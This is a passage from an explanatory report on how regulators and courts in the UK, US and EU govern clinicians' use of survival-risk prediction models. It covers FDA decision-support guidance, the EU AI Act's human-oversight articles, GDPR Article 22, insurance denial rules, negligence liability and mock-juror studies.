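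Clinicians can still help to write the rule. In the UK, the Liver Advisory Group drafts the allocation policy, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* gives every liver transplant centre a vote on it. Doctors thus use their judgement together, before anyone knows which patient will gain. Patients need a say as well, because these are choices about values. Manas's bulletin reports that the advisory groups now have patient partners and cannot hold a valid meeting without them. But the patient group that objected to the five-year limit in 2015 was also consulted, so those who draft the policy should have to answer such objections publicly.

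A review board should decide exceptions to survival scores, because it sees requests from many hospitals and can hold them all to the same standard of evidence. Doctors can then argue as hard as they like for their own patients, since the board weighs each claim against those of other patients. Boards may still favour hospitals with the time and skill to write persuasive applications, which is a good reason to make common exceptions automatic.

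The treating clinician has to make sure the data are right, apply for an exception when the score misses something, and decide whether to accept a particular organ. The last decision involves a lot of judgement. In the first seven and a half years of the British scheme, 69 patients received 11 or more offers, and one received 34. When a surgeon declines a liver because it is too large for her patient, the next patient on the list can have it, so putting her own patient first usually deprives nobody else of a transplant. The clinician also needs to understand the score well enough to explain it, which Sarah Meredith's doctors could not do.

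## What regulators and courts require of the clinician

Several kinds of law apply to a clinician's use of a survival-risk model, including medical device, data protection, insurance and negligence law. Some rules require only that the clinician be able to check the prediction, while others require someone to check it or to have real authority over the decision. Most of these duties fall on software makers, hospitals and insurers, and only negligence law deals mainly with what the clinician did.

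### Decision support and US device law

American law generally treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts clinical decision support that meets four criteria:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
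2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the recommendation.

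The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance revised in January, explains how the agency applies these criteria. A single blood result in a patient's record counts as medical information, so a model that uses routine laboratory results can meet the first two criteria. A model that uses repeated measurements, such as hourly heart rates, fails the first criterion because they count as a pattern.

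Under the third criterion, the software must not replace or direct the clinician's judgement. A ranked list of treatments is acceptable, but a specific diagnosis or instruction is not. As an exception, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An article in the National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the agency will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

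To satisfy the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers state the software's purpose, its inputs and the patients it is for. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested it, and on whom. The output should alert the clinician to missing or unexpected patient data. This would help, for example, a doctor whose software had treated a missing blood test as normal.

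In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases and the decision is not urgent, but it fails the fourth criterion because clinicians cannot see which facts from the record it used, which variables most influenced the suggestions, or whether the test data were independent of the training data. A survival-risk model that displayed only "34%" would fail for the same reasons. Makers can easily list the inputs to a points score. They could also list the inputs to a model with 559 variables, but few clinicians could work out from that list why one patient's risk was high.

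Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. But *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, concludes that the agency kept many of its existing policies. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA did not seek public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

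### Two predictions of death after a lung transplant

One example in the guidance is a survival-risk model that uses clinical characteristics and published evidence to estimate a patient's risk of death and complications within 90 days and within a year of a lung transplant. A clinician reviews the estimate and uses it to plan the transplant and discuss it with the patient. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for this software.

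The agency would continue to oversee software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death during the operation or the hospital stay, if it is meant to guide an immediate escalation of care. It would also continue to oversee a version of the planning tool that uses medical images, genomic data or other sources that are not well understood and accepted for that purpose.

The main reason for the distinction is time. A surgeon planning a transplant can look up how the developers tested the model, but a nurse responding to an alarm cannot. The FDA also warns that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. This is a sensible reason to regulate urgent predictions more strictly, but it does not show that clinicians with more time will spend it checking the model. The oncologists who accepted forecasts from a nonexistent algorithm did not have to act urgently.

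Enforcement discretion is also weaker than an exemption, because the agency has only chosen not to enforce the rules against a product and could reverse that decision without new legislation.

Other survival-risk models resemble one version or the other. A model that predicts death within six months and prompts serious illness conversations is much like the planning tool. The Epic Deterioration Index, which software recalculates every 15 minutes, is closer to another of the FDA's examples, an alert based on hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings. The agency regulates that alert as a device. The model that predicts death within seven days of a stem-cell transplant is harder to classify, because the FDA would oversee a tool that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours but gives no cut-off between 24 hours and 90 days.

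None of the examples covers a referral that goes ahead unless a clinician cancels it, like the one in the Tennessee trial. Software that acts when the clinician does nothing does more than support her judgement, though a maker could argue that she still decides. A cautious maker would therefore ask the FDA first.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makers of AI systems classed as high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

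Neither article requires a clinician to check every prediction. When someone uses facial recognition or a similar system to identify a person remotely, Article 14 generally forbids acting on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act has no similar rule for a prediction that a patient will die.

Most survival-risk software would fall into the high-risk class as a medical device. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a product is high-risk when device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for the vast majority of medical AI. Under the current device rules, software that informs treatment decisions generally needs such an assessment. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients may not need one, which could keep the model out of the high-risk class. A points score that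 a doctor adds up by hand is not an AI system.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. For high-risk systems on a separate list, which includes tools for triaging emergency patients, the start date is now 2 December 2027. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the changes took effect on 27 July 2026.

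Even after those dates, the high-risk rules will not apply to many older models. A system already on the market must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Makers may put off redesigning an old model to avoid the rules, even if a new design would predict better.

The amendments also weakened a duty to train staff. The original Act required organisations to ensure that staff who use AI systems know enough about them, but the amended Act only requires organisations to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Hospitals will still have to choose competent people to oversee high-risk systems once Article 26 applies to them.

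The device industry wanted medical products to follow device law alone. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe complains that lawmakers exempted industrial AI but refused to exempt medical devices. However, the European Parliament and Council allowed the European Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection.

The industry may still get much of what it wanted from a separate reform of device law, which the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025. The reform would also amend the AI Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, it would move medical devices to another part of the Act, so that the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, would no longer apply to them directly.

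An article from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2026) warns that safeguards such as human oversight would then not apply systematically unless the Commission reintroduced them. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, largely kept the Commission's proposal. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing bodies, criticised the result and warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such tests, so it is not neutral. The vote does not change the law, and the Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

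### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already applies to survival-risk models. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone an operation would probably be significant enough to qualify, but offering them a conversation about the end of life might not be.

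Under 2018 guidelines from European data-protection authorities, a hospital cannot avoid Article 22 by having a doctor give token approval to each decision. The doctor must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. But a German court had found that banks almost always refused loans when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

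The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If the bank's refusal had counted as the only decision, the woman could not have got an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Patients can face the same problem when a vendor calculates their risk and the hospital's doctors cannot explain it.

If a vendor's model scores 1,000 patients for a scarce treatment, and doctors refuse it to 198 of the 200 with the lowest predicted benefit, a doctor has formally made each decision. After SCHUFA, a patient could argue that the score had in effect decided. That ruling concerned contracts, and how far courts will extend it to medicine is not settled. A patient in the EU would have an easier case against a scheme like Britain's liver allocation, in which no doctor could override the score, because the scheme's managers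 could not point to a human decision.

The ruling creates a difficulty for the actuarial view, because doctors who follow a well-tested formula in nearly every case, as that view recommends, also draw strongly on it. The GDPR still allows automated decisions with the person's explicit consent or under a law that contains suitable safeguards, with stricter conditions for health data. But a hospital that wants its doctors to defer to a formula should check that it has such a legal basis, instead of assuming that a doctor's signature takes the decision outside Article 22.

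In February 2025 the same court ruled that people subject to such a decision can demand an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result. The company involved, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, could not meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula. A patient would need to hear, for instance, that her age and kidney function had lowered her score and how different values would have changed it.

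### American rules on bias and transparency

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but in 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule on discrimination in clinical tools. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health care. The rule covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, from a neural network to a paper flowchart. Hospitals had to comply from May 2025.

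A federal rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The rule does not ban those inputs. Almost every survival-risk model uses age, so hospitals need to examine nearly all of them. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's protections relating to gender identity, but not its other protections.

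Looking for such inputs would not reveal every biased model. The SOFA score does not include race, but it overestimated deaths among Black patients, probably in part because it uses creatinine, which looks like a neutral laboratory result. A hospital that used the score to ration care could still break the rule's general ban on discrimination. To find the bias, it would have to compare predicted and actual deaths in each group.

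A separate 2024 rule required makers of federally certified health-record software to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, including its inputs, its intended use, and how the developers had tested its accuracy and fairness. The requirement took effect in January 2025. In December of that year, the department proposed dropping it to reduce the burden on software makers. Without the requirement, a hospital would have to negotiate for the same information when it bought the software.

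Neither rule requires a clinician to review a prediction. The rules fit the institutional approach better because they make hospitals and vendors responsible for the tool's quality.

### Who can refuse to pay for care

Insurance rules come closest to requiring a human decision. Medicare Advantage insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. Before they refuse care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with appropriate expertise must review the case.

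In February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare said that Medicare Advantage insurers may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit accuse UnitedHealth of ending coverage this way. The agency later proposed more explicit rules on AI in Medicare Advantage plans, but did not include them in its final rule of April 2025.

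Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, began a trial of AI-assisted review in six states in January 2026. Technology companies check requests for certain treatments before Medicare agrees to pay. Software may help assess a request, but only a licensed clinician may refuse it.

Several states have similar laws. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. AI must not make that decision or rely solely on group data. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial personally, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, so a large share of Americans insured through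 work aren't covered by these rules.

Arizona's wording addresses a real problem, which is that a doctor can sign a denial without reading the file. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to help refuse more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and described the system as a simple tool for speeding up payment.

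These laws protect patients mainly from wrongful refusals. An insurer can usually let software approve care without a doctor's review. That makes sense if a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval, and hospitals could follow the same principle. A hospital might let a model book serious illness conversations automatically, for example, but require a clinician who has examined the patient for any decision to withhold treatment.

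### Negligence when a doctor follows or rejects a model

A patient who sues for negligence must normally show that the doctor failed to provide reasonable care and that this caused harm. Courts have traditionally compared the doctor's conduct with what other competent doctors do. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what this means for doctors who receive advice from AI. The table applies their reasoning to cases in which the patient is harmed.

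| | AI recommends standard care | AI recommends unusual care |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows the advice | Liability unlikely | Liability likely |
| Doctor rejects the advice | Liability likely | Liability unlikely |

In every scenario, liability depends on whether the patient received standard care. The safest course for a doctor is therefore to use the AI to confirm what she would have done anyway, even if its recommendations to do something else are sometimes well founded. Price and his colleagues expected this to change if using AI became part of standard care. A doctor who ignored a well-tested model might then have to explain why.

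A survival-risk model often estimates risk without recommending any action, which makes the table harder to apply. If a doctor sends a man with chest pain home without examining him, she can't defend that decision by citing the model's 2% risk of death, because a competent doctor would have examined him. If she did examine him, a low risk from a model with a good record at her hospital is evidence that sending him home was reasonable.

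Proving that a bad decision caused a death can be harder than proving negligence, because a family usually has to show that the negligence more likely than not caused the death. In the imaginary hospital that withheld radiotherapy from 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 80 died instead of 60. If radiotherapy harmed nobody, the rule caused 20 of those 80 deaths. The probability that it caused any one of them is therefore 25%, so all 80 families could lose even if a court found the rule negligent.

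In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake had delayed a man's cancer treatment and reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because his chance had been below 50% even before the mistake. Some American states award damages for the lost chance itself. Under the approach Massachusetts adopted in 2008, each family in the radiotherapy example could claim 20% of the damages for a death. Liability is a weak safeguard for the patients whom survival-risk models most often flag, because many of them already have a poor prognosis.

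Patients can also sue a hospital for choosing a bad tool or using it carelessly. Suing the maker has been difficult in the United States, where courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product. In the EU, however, a new product liability directive covers software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not show that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the technology makes one too hard to prove.

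### Whom mock jurors blame

Few malpractice cases about AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer published an experiment in which 2,000 American adults each read about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI system and whose patient was later harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected it and provided standard care gained no similar protection, although the legal analysis suggests that standard care should protect them.

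Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported a larger effect in 2025. About 1,300 adults read about a radiologist whom a patient had sued for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI. When an AI system had also missed the bleed, 50% did, which was not clearly different. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not, 73% sided with the patient. Participants were less likely to do so in that situation if they were told how often the AI raised false alarms.

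In a 2026 follow-up, mock jurors blamed the radiologist less if he had read the scan first alone and then with the AI's result than if he had read it only once, with the AI's result. Recording a first opinion may therefore protect doctors as well as help hospitals measure their judgement.

These participants read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, follow a judge's instructions and discuss the case with each other. A missed bleed is also easier to judge afterwards than a forecast. The results still suggest that rejecting a warning that turns out to be right is riskier for a doctor than making the same mistake as the AI.

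The threat of lawsuits could discourage doctors from overriding a model even when they are right to. If a doctor rejects 100 warnings that patients need urgent surgery, and 90 of the warnings are false, the ten patients who did need surgery may sue. The 90 she spared a needless operation have no reason to, so no court will hear about them. A doctor who thinks about lawsuits may therefore accept all 100 warnings. Hospital records of doctors' overrides could reduce this pressure by giving her evidence to use in court.

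### Ability to review, actual review and authority to decide

The rules differ in who must comply and in how much they require of the person who sees the prediction.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption for decision support | Software maker | The clinician is able to review the basis of a recommendation |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (medical devices from August 2028) | Maker and hospital | A competent person is able to oversee the system and has authority to override it |
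| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisation responsible for the decision | A person with authority considers the case, unless the law allows an automated decision |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Insurer | A qualified professional reviews the case before a denial |
| California and Arizona insurance laws | Insurer | A qualified professional makes the decision to deny |
| Negligence law | Mainly the doctor | The patient receives reasonable care, whatever the model predicted |

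If a doctor glances at a prediction for two seconds and accepts it, the software can still qualify for the FDA's exemption, because the exemption depends on what the maker enables her to do. Her hospital could comply with the AI Act if she had the training, authority and time to override the model. Under the GDPR, her review looks like token approval. An insurer's medical director who did the same in Arizona would almost certainly break the law. In a negligence case, the brief review would matter only if the patient was harmed and a more careful doctor would have prevented the harm.

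A rule meant to protect patients from a model's mistakes has to require both careful review and the authority to change the outcome, since a doctor can have one without the other. This applies at least to decisions that can lead to a patient's death. In the British liver scheme, doctors could not override a patient's score, however long they studied it. At Cigna, according to ProPublica's report, doctors had the authority to decide but hardly looked at the claims.

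Clinician oversight would also need some evidence that it works, which Ben Green wants organisations to provide before they rely on human oversight. The FDA comes close to asking for this when it suggests that some developers may need usability tests to show that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. Tests with planted errors would go further by showing whether clinicians reject wrong predictions.
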